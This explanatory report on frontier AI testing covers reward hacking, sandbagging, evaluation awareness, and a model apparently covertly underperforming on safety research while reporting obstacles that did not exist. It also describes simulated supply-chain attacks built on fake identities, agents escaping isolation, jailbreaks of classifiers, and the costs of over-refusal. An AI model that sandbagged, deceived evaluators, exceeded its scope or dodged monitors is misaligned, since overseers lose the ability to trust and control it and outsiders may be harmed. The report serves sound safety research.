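Counting cheating attempts as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Discarding them seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. None of these methods corrects for cheating that METR did not detect.

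Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgment was probably sound, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

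Testers can fix the bugs that models exploit and write clearer instructions, since METR believes the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. They should also record how the model cheated, because finding a flaw in a test environment may be evidence of hacking ability, even if it is weak evidence of research ability.

### Models that conceal their abilities

A model might also do badly on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as a model concealing its true capabilities. Sandbagging differs from a refusal, in which the model openly declines the task and the tester can see that it did not try. It also differs from weak elicitation, in which a model fails because of a poor prompt or missing tools.

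Developers can get misleadingly low scores even when the model is not sandbagging. A company that would have to add expensive safeguards after a high score has a reason not to try hard to get one. Five of the twelve frameworks that METR compared did not commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities. Outside testing might solve this problem, but better detection of sandbagging would not.

A future model might sandbag to avoid restrictions, or a malicious developer might train it to underperform and deceive testers. Taylor and colleagues add that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident. For example, the training that produces a helpful-only model might remove its open refusals but leave it underperforming covertly. Testers therefore can't assume that such a model's scores show everything it can do.

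Early research suggested that models had some of the abilities needed for sandbagging. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues found that models could adjust how well they did on tests, and Apollo Research found that models could scheme in scenarios designed to encourage it. Taylor and colleagues cite both findings but think basic monitoring would probably catch current models that tried to sandbag.

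Sandbagging is hard to measure because testers may not know how well the model could have done. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this by giving a model the same kind of harmless task with and without a note describing it as a test of dangerous capabilities. A lower score with the note suggests that the model is holding back. The researchers had instructed the model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, so the experiment can show whether the comparison works, but not how often models sandbag without being told to.

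### Looking for hidden abilities

To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by training them to do well only when the prompt contained a password. They could measure each model's full ability with the password and then try to recover it without the password.

Training often recovered the hidden performance. For tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem could also restore performance on others, even when the researchers had locked each kind with a different password. But poor demonstrations recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used.

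Taylor and colleagues made sandbagging harder to detect by setting one team against another. The first team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits to mislead the second team, which had to identify the sandbaggers.

In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one model correctly. They were more than 90 percent confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and the only model they considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger.

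In the second round, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task could fully restore the performance of both sandbaggers, but the investigators ran out of time to try it on every task. Training also sometimes improved the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

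For assessing danger, it may not matter much whether training reveals a hidden ability or teaches a new one. If a small amount of training lets a model do something dangerous, an attacker with the weights could do the same training. The distinction matters more for deciding whether to trust the model, because one that hides its abilities may deceive people in other ways. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test tasks for now to remove any sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether there was any.

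The contest gives reason not to rely on detection, but it involved only one group of investigators and a small number of models. The sandbagging models may also have been unusual, because they were trained directly to underperform and so did not have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might have noticed.

Researchers have also studied ways to detect sandbagging that don't involve training the model, each with limits:

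- Adding random noise to a model's weights can disrupt the underperformance while leaving some of the real ability intact. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), this requires access to the weights, which outside testers often lack.
- Monitors can read a model's written reasoning, but the same paper cites a 2025 study in which models sandbagged undetected 16 to 36 percent of the time.
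- Probes look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that they work differently from model to model and often miss kinds of deception they were not built for.

### When training is not enough

Training is least reliable when testers have no good examples of the task. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, neither training on different tasks nor training a model not to refuse reliably exposed sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that testers may be unable to provide good demonstrations if a model's hidden abilities exceed human ones.

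Testers can sometimes use reinforcement learning instead, rewarding good answers without writing any themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this often recovered most of the hidden performance, but it only works if the model produces some good answers to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to resist this process, which withheld their abilities on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. The paper also reports that current frontier models can reason explicitly about resisting such training if they know enough about how it works, although this is weaker evidence than showing that they would resist it successfully.

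These limits matter most for the highest thresholds, where the tasks go beyond standard laboratory techniques that a biologist can demonstrate. Nobody can demonstrate how to design a weapon that no one has invented or solve a research problem that has defeated every expert. A low score on such a task, even after training, is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 sensibly required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

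## Alignment tests and models that recognise them

The tests described so far measure what a model can do. But models also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer can call a model safe in this respect either because it is incapable of serious damage or because it would not choose to cause it.

### Could not and would not

An inability argument is that a model would fail at serious sabotage even if it tried, while a propensity argument is that it would not try, although it might succeed if it did.

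Inability is easier to test, because testers can instruct a model to attempt the sabotage and watch whether it fails, without knowing how it behaves when left alone. In November 2024, AISI published a template for showing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't carry out sabotage leading to catastrophe. This argument can "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

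For cyberattacks, the best models have probably reached that point. According to Help Net Security, the two Astra models that solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it accepted that its safeguards had to cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by attackers.

Propensity is harder to establish because the claim covers every situation in which people will use the model, including ones nobody thought to test. Even a very low rate of misconduct can matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra never seemed to be following a broader misaligned plan. By the rule for repeated failures, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, a model might follow such a plan about 55 times in a million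 such tasks.

### How testers look for misconduct

An alignment test measures whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. In the most common kind, testers stage a situation in which misconduct would help the model finish its task. For example, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted a second flag in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. Capturing that flag was much easier than solving the assigned problem. The table compares the two models on this test and four others. Both models were tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

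| Staged situation | What counted as misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard hacking problem with an easier, forbidden target nearby | A substantial attack on the forbidden target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A reviewing model has just blocked a command | Retrying the command or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access restriction stands in the way | Trying to get around it | 64% | 19% |
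| A message board urges the model to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Workplace software, with ambiguous requests and complex permissions | Any of several harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor, but two of the three zeros come from tests that resemble the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to reproduce the incident, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions. It also wrote some of the tests after Astra finished training. Still, a company that has just studied one failure is likely to fix it better than failures it has not seen. OpenAI warns that the result on the forbidden target is limited evidence about other tasks.

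Automated audits test models in more situations. One model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use, and another model or a person then looks for misconduct in the transcripts. Because nobody has to build a working environment, testers can run thousands of conversations and catch rare behaviour. In one Apollo Research test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At Astra's rate, there is about an 84 percent chance that 100 runs would include no falsification.

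Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. They might find a pattern that distinguishes deceptive answers from honest ones, then check for it in other answers. Such a probe could reveal deception that the model never mentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic plans to make this kind of research a meaningful part of its alignment assessments. However, probes can miss some deception, just as they can miss some sandbagging.

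Finally, developers can review what a model does in real work. They normally have to deploy the model first, so OpenAI also uses a simulation based on its own staff's past coding tasks. The simulation gives the new model the conversation from an old task, without the final turn, and has it produce that turn. Another model simulates the tools, and a monitor rates any misconduct from 0 to 4.

In the 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 level 3 flags, about twice as many as Astra. The simulation therefore supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement was much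 smaller than in the staged tests.

### An attack that nobody requested

In a test based on real cases, AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. Earlier in 2026, AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

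For its new evaluation, AISI simulated a similar situation. The model received a difficult hacking challenge and a summary of earlier failed attempts. It also seemed to have internet access, left on by accident, but other models simulated the results of everything it did, so it could not reach any real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack hides harmful code in software that other people will later install. GPT-5.5 never completed one, though AISI ran fewer tests of that model, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

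Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which Astra chose a piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. Astra then invented several identities, sent the project harmless contributions to gain trust, and used other false accounts to post supportive comments. This deceived the simulated reviewer into approving the malicious code.

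In a group of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always considered in its written reasoning what was in scope, so it did not simply overlook the limits of its task. It often asked for permission before acting, which neither earlier model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

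Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's announcement, gives results for two versions of the challenge. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the 12 percent rate is well below 29.2 percent, so the rate seems to depend heavily on the exact scenario or on what the testers count as misbehaviour.

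The 29.2 percent figure also combines propensity with ability. A model has to be good at programming and deception to complete this attack, so an older model might have tried as often and failed more. GPT-5.5's zero could partly reflect a lack of ability. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use, but it is good evidence for the narrower claim that a model which never touched the forbidden target in OpenAI's test would attack outsiders in a different test.

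### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day AISI published its finding, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the problem AISI found and to the worry that safeguards sufficient for Astra may not be sufficient for its successors.

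This shows that an alignment test can stop a release. OpenAI's framework did not clearly require the decision, since it has no threshold for misalignment. The company made a judgment about one model, and nobody outside the company knows what result would have been good enough for release.

OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's standard for release therefore seems to be roughly the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, the model that carried out AISI's simulated attacks.

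### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It differs from sandbagging, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best, and a model whose developer trained it to fail certain questions can sandbag without recognising the test. The two are most worrying together, because a model trying to hide an ability would first need to recognise when it was being tested.

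Mowshowitz suspects that this has begun to happen. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests, while one outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He thinks the model recognised that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. Ordinary differences between tests would also fit the results, and he offers no experiment that separates the two explanations.

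Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking models to tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. This means that, given one random test transcript and one random real transcript, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

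That experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. To find out whether it considers the possibility unprompted, testers count how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental OpenAI training run.

The rates in 2026 were often higher. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 percent at the high setting. Astra's rate was much lower in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, at 9.6 percent, presumably because the tasks were real ones, but this was still higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.8 percent on the same tasks. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

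These counts miss any recognition that a model does not write down, which matters more as models get better at controlling their written reasoning. In tests reported by Financial Express, Astra followed instructions to modify medium-length reasoning 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect.

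OpenAI also tracks metagaming, a broader habit in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Oversight gaming is OpenAI's term for acting on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The distinction is useful because much metagaming may be harmless. On the hacking problems with a forbidden target, for example, Astra mostly wondered whether the task was deliberately impossible. But OpenAI uses another model to identify oversight gaming from the written reasoning, and accepts that this cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

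Apollo found little misconduct in Astra, but it believed the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. Astra had shown high awareness of being tested, and the testing lasted only three days. AISI did see Astra attack in its supply-chain scenario, but Astra often considered that the scenario might be a simulation, sometimes because it had spotted real inaccuracies. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, AISI's result is much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

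Awareness can therefore make a bad result look worse than it should, as well as making a good one look better.

### Does awareness make the tests worthless?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. Models can tell when someone is testing them.
2. They behave differently when they can tell.
3. The difference hides misconduct that would occur in real use.

Good evidence supports the first premise. Besides Needham and colleagues' results, AISI reported in April 2026 that, despite its countermeasures, an agent working inside one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

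But models also mistake tests for real use and real use for tests. The Claude models that broke into three real organisations mostly treated them as part of an exercise. When a model writes that it may be in a test, this is often little more than a guess. This limits the argument, because a model can reserve its good behaviour for tests only if it can identify them reliably. However, a model that mistakes a real organisation for part of a simulation may still attack it.

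There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In research from September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI varied how much models' written reasoning discussed being tested. Covert misbehaviour became less common as this awareness increased and more common as it decreased. Apollo and OpenAI had been training models not to misbehave in this way, and the training seemed to work, but they concluded that awareness of being tested might explain part of the improvement.

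However, OpenAI compared Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol again after leaving out every simulated coding task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags, close to the 53 percent for the full set. So the awareness that the models put into words does not explain Astra's advantage on these tasks. The comparison cannot rule out that the models recognised tests without saying so. It also shows only that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and both models might behave worse outside the simulation.

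If the second premise holds, the more often a model recognises tests, the more distorted their results will be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half the tests, testers will observe a rate of 5 percent, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 99 percent of them, they will observe a rate of 0.1 percent.

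The third premise is the weakest, because supporting it requires finding misconduct in real use that the tests missed, and showing that they missed it because the model recognised them as tests. The closest case so far concerns safety research. AISI tested whether Astra would sabotage such research unprompted and found no instances. The earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* also found no confirmed sabotage by any of four frontier models, though two Claude models often refused to take part.

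But OpenAI's researchers later noticed that Astra did worse work on their own safety projects. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, they saw it add unnecessary steps, abandon working solutions, and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

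OpenAI then built a test to measure the effect. It gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 percent of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the capabilities tasks. Instructing it to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly.

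The tests had clearly missed something that mattered, but that doesn't mean Astra had recognised AISI's tests and behaved well for that reason. OpenAI's later evaluation was also a test, yet it revealed the problem, which suggests that the earlier tests had looked for a different kind of sabotage. AISI says of its own work that past incidents are a good guide to what to test for, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an open problem.

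Alignment tests can still be informative. Astra's misconduct in some tests was, even though the model often suspected a simulation. But the argument undermines the inference from a clean result to the claim that the model would not misbehave, and a propensity argument depends on that inference.

### Three remedies

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI checked its coding simulation by showing GPT-5.6 Sol a real transcript and a simulated one and asking which was real. The model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where a perfect imitation would give 50 percent. That is impressive, but Astra may be better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling them apart. The tasks were also ordinary office work. Day-to-day coding gives a model few chances to do something catastrophic, so a scenario that offers one is more likely to look staged.

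More realistic tests can also put people at risk. AISI's most realistic test gave agents live internet access, and they targeted real people. The simulation AISI built afterwards put nobody at risk, but because it was a simulation, AISI could not be sure what Astra's behaviour in it meant.

Another approach is to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. Researchers record its internal activity on prompts that look like tests and on similar prompts that look like real use. They average each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a pattern that roughly represents "this is a test". They then remove this pattern while the model takes an alignment test and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some misbehaviour became more common.

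Suppressing a model's recognition of a test is the most direct way to check the second premise, since the scenario stays the same and only the recognition changes. But researchers can't easily tell whether they have removed all of the recognition or only the part they found. Changing a model's internal activity can also impair it in other ways, so some of the extra misconduct might come from that damage. Outside testers can't use the method unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

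The remaining remedy is to rely more on data from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Researchers noticed Astra's poor work on safety research during real use, without looking for it. That is a strong reason to give a new model a period of limited internal use before a wider release, as OpenAI now does.

But real use reveals misconduct only after it has happened, and only if somebody notices it. The delay is acceptable for a badly done coding task, but much less so for an attack on another company or the sabotage of a successor's training. OpenAI's monitors missed most of Astra's underperformance, and people caught it because they knew what good work on their own projects looked like. As models take on research that their supervisors cannot easily judge, fewer people will be able to catch such underperformance.

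## Tests of safeguards, and the safety case

By late 2026, the leading developers could no longer rule out several dangerous capabilities in their best models, and passing alignment tests did not establish that a model would behave well in real use. When developers released such a model, they relied on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Safeguards can fail, so developers have to test how well they work.

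### What testers measure

| Safeguard | What it does | How testers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Attack success rate, and the share of harmless requests the model refuses |
| Classifiers | Block dangerous requests and answers | The same two rates, and the hours an expert needs to find a general bypass |
| Account checks | Limit some abilities to verified users | The share of impostors who get through, and of genuine researchers who don't |
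| Monitoring | Looks for misuse and misbehaviour | The share of incidents caught, and the time taken to detect and stop them |
| Security of the weights | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Staged break-ins, known as penetration tests |

The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests for prohibited cyber help, so its attack success rate was at most 8.5 percent. At 8.5 percent, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

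An average over many attacks is also a poor measure of how well the best one works. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question, can reuse it. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. This makes sense for biological weapons because a novice would need help with many steps, so one answer would not get them far. Testers therefore also record how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

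A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also have to count the harmless requests a model refuses. Suppose 10 in every million requests seek help with a weapon, and a classifier blocks 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of the rest. For every million requests, it would block nine or ten dangerous ones and about 4,000 harmless ones.

In a reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that, despite months of work on its classifiers, Anthropic still has to wrongly block a significant number of legitimate biological requests to miss very few dangerous ones. He says biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

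### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the first large test of such a safeguard in January 2025, in *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model used these rules to write many examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and Anthropic trained two classifiers on them. One checks what the user asks, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new examples.

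Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered a reward for a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic then built a version that people could use. On 10,000 attacks written by a model, the attack success rate fell from 86 percent without classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The refusal rate for ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 percent more computation.

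These results are impressive, but the two sets of numbers come from different systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people, while the evidence for the practical version came mostly from automated attacks. When Anthropic put a version online for the public to attack in February 2025, a few people got past every level of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak. The classifiers had made such jailbreaks much harder to find but had not prevented them.

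In its current policy, Anthropic still uses this system as a benchmark, promising classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also warns that it cannot guarantee safety against attackers who keep adapting. A fixed minimum for robustness gives less protection as attackers improve.

### What later tests found

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI, the UK institute, compared how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. They took about 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long. AISI still found such a jailbreak in every system it tested.

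The seven-hour figure is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor estimate of how long an attacker would need. AISI's experts know much more about attacking models than most people who want a weapon, and they may get help from the developer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came. The company also found that testers who worked with it over a long period uncovered more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation would. Surviving one short test is therefore fairly weak evidence that a safeguard is strong.

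Automation has since made this work much faster. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, and it finished on 6 October 2026.

The comparison paired eight questions from the bug bounties with three generations of the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, for 24 pairs in total. Anthropic reports that its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

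This should help Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, which is useful if it can also repair them quickly. But the result compares two groups of attackers, so it doesn't establish how strong the classifiers are. Anthropic plans to publish the details later. Outsiders may also build similar systems, and a safeguard that once took a person weeks to defeat might then last a day or two.

### How quickly developers notice

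Monitoring matters most when another safeguard has already failed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its models in stages. Simple classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, AI investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, and alert a person if necessary.

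OpenAI claims, based on a replay of the records, that this system would have caught July's attack on Hugging Face in time. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The escape of 20 September was a better test, because nobody had prepared for it. An agent in training had sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the times:

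- The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes.
- A person began to review the alert 3 minutes later.
- Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours.

Detection worked well, but the response was slow. Staff seem to have taken far longer than the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed for ruling out a false alarm.

OpenAI has a faster way to stop a model once someone decides to. A central system called Control Room halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It works from the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output also stops.

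Most of the delay in September therefore came from people deciding what to do. OpenAI has since recommended pausing a training run automatically when nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, but that would not have helped then, because someone responded within minutes. OpenAI now also stops work automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which would have helped.

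Response times also cover only the incidents that a monitor catches. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of Astra's poor work on safety research, so those cases have no response time. InfoCom reports that OpenAI found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Astra fits that pattern, since it controls its written reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

### When layers fail together

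Developers use several safeguards at once so that one can stop what another misses. Suppose that a dangerous request has to pass three layers, and that each layer misses 10 percent of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1 percent of attacks pass all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks use a trick that defeats all three layers, perhaps because the developer trained them on similar examples. Each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, so testing each layer separately gives the same results as before. But at least 5 percent of attacks now get through all three, 50 times as many.

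A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help. A layer that fails for unrelated reasons, such as an identity check, would cut the share of attacks that get through from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent if it also missed one attack in ten. Developers should therefore test the whole system as well as its parts, and look for layers that work differently.

July's escape at OpenAI is a real example of safeguards failing together. The company meant to isolate its agents from one another and from the internet, but both barriers depended on one shared service, which the agents used to get around them. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the rebuilt environment, which tests the barriers in combination.

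### Reviews at each stage

The right mix of safeguards changes as a model moves from training to release. OpenAI's November 2026 account divides this process into three stages, and a model needs to pass a safety review before entering the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
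| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the fact |

OpenAI isolates its models during research because it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 lists three further reasons for strict controls. The models' safety training is unfinished. Researchers sometimes use the models on a larger scale than the public does, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

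OpenAI calls the move to internal deployment a major change in risk, because the model gains access to the internet, Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily it can be monitored. It also adds the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that it will later use in the public release. Before external release, it runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use.

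The public stage brings in people who want to cause harm, but it also gives OpenAI more to investigate. Staff and AI agents can compare activity across several accounts, which may reveal a plan that no single conversation would.

These reviews improve on a single check before release, especially for models that are dangerous when used inside the company. Their value depends on the standard for passing them. OpenAI says it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's abilities and access, which leaves the reviewers to decide what counts as sufficient.

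### What a safety case is

A safety case puts that judgment in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

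A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use. It divides that claim into smaller ones, with an argument for why they are enough to establish the main claim and evidence for each, such as a test result. A good case also lists the doubts that would defeat it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

Take a model that knows enough to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer wants to offer it to the public, and claims that doing so will not make novices significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A short case might look like this:

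| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Novices can't reliably get dangerous help through the product | Experts with generous time found no universal jailbreak | Attackers have better tools than the testers had |
| If someone does find a bypass, staff will close it before it helps much | In drills, staff found and closed planted bypasses within two days | A novice could get everything they need in one day |
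| Only genuine researchers can use the version without classifiers | Testers posing as researchers failed the identity checks | A genuine researcher shares the account |
| Nobody can steal the weights and remove the safeguards | Penetration testers failed to reach them | A thief is more skilled than the testers |

The safety case depends on the claim that these are all the ways a novice could get the model's help. If a route is missing, such as a leaked employee account, the case fails even if every row is true.

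The rows also support one another. If a novice would need help throughout a six-month project and staff close each bypass within two days, the novice would need about 90 bypasses in a row. That is a strong argument even if each bypass takes only a few hours to find. But it fails if the novice can save all the necessary advice on the first day, so the developer would need evidence about how novices use such help. The uplift trials described earlier could provide some.

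Anthropic published a much longer argument of this kind, about misalignment, in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The relevant part makes eight main claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the models covered by the report, and its alignment tests. In each of the four, Anthropic rates the danger as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

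Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. If models recognise alignment tests and behave better in them, the tests of the new models and the good record of the old ones could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. Because the report sets out its claims separately, a reader can find the shared weakness and consider how much it weakens the conclusion.

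### Where the frameworks ask for one

**Google** has the clearest requirement for a safety case. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google must add a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk. Its reviewers consider the case before external release and, for the AI research levels, before high-risk internal use. The case can draw on how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely people will use the model, and how its abilities might improve later. Google may revise it after release if incidents or other new information emerge. Tracked Capability Levels, which include Google's only level for stealth and situational awareness, don't require a safety case.

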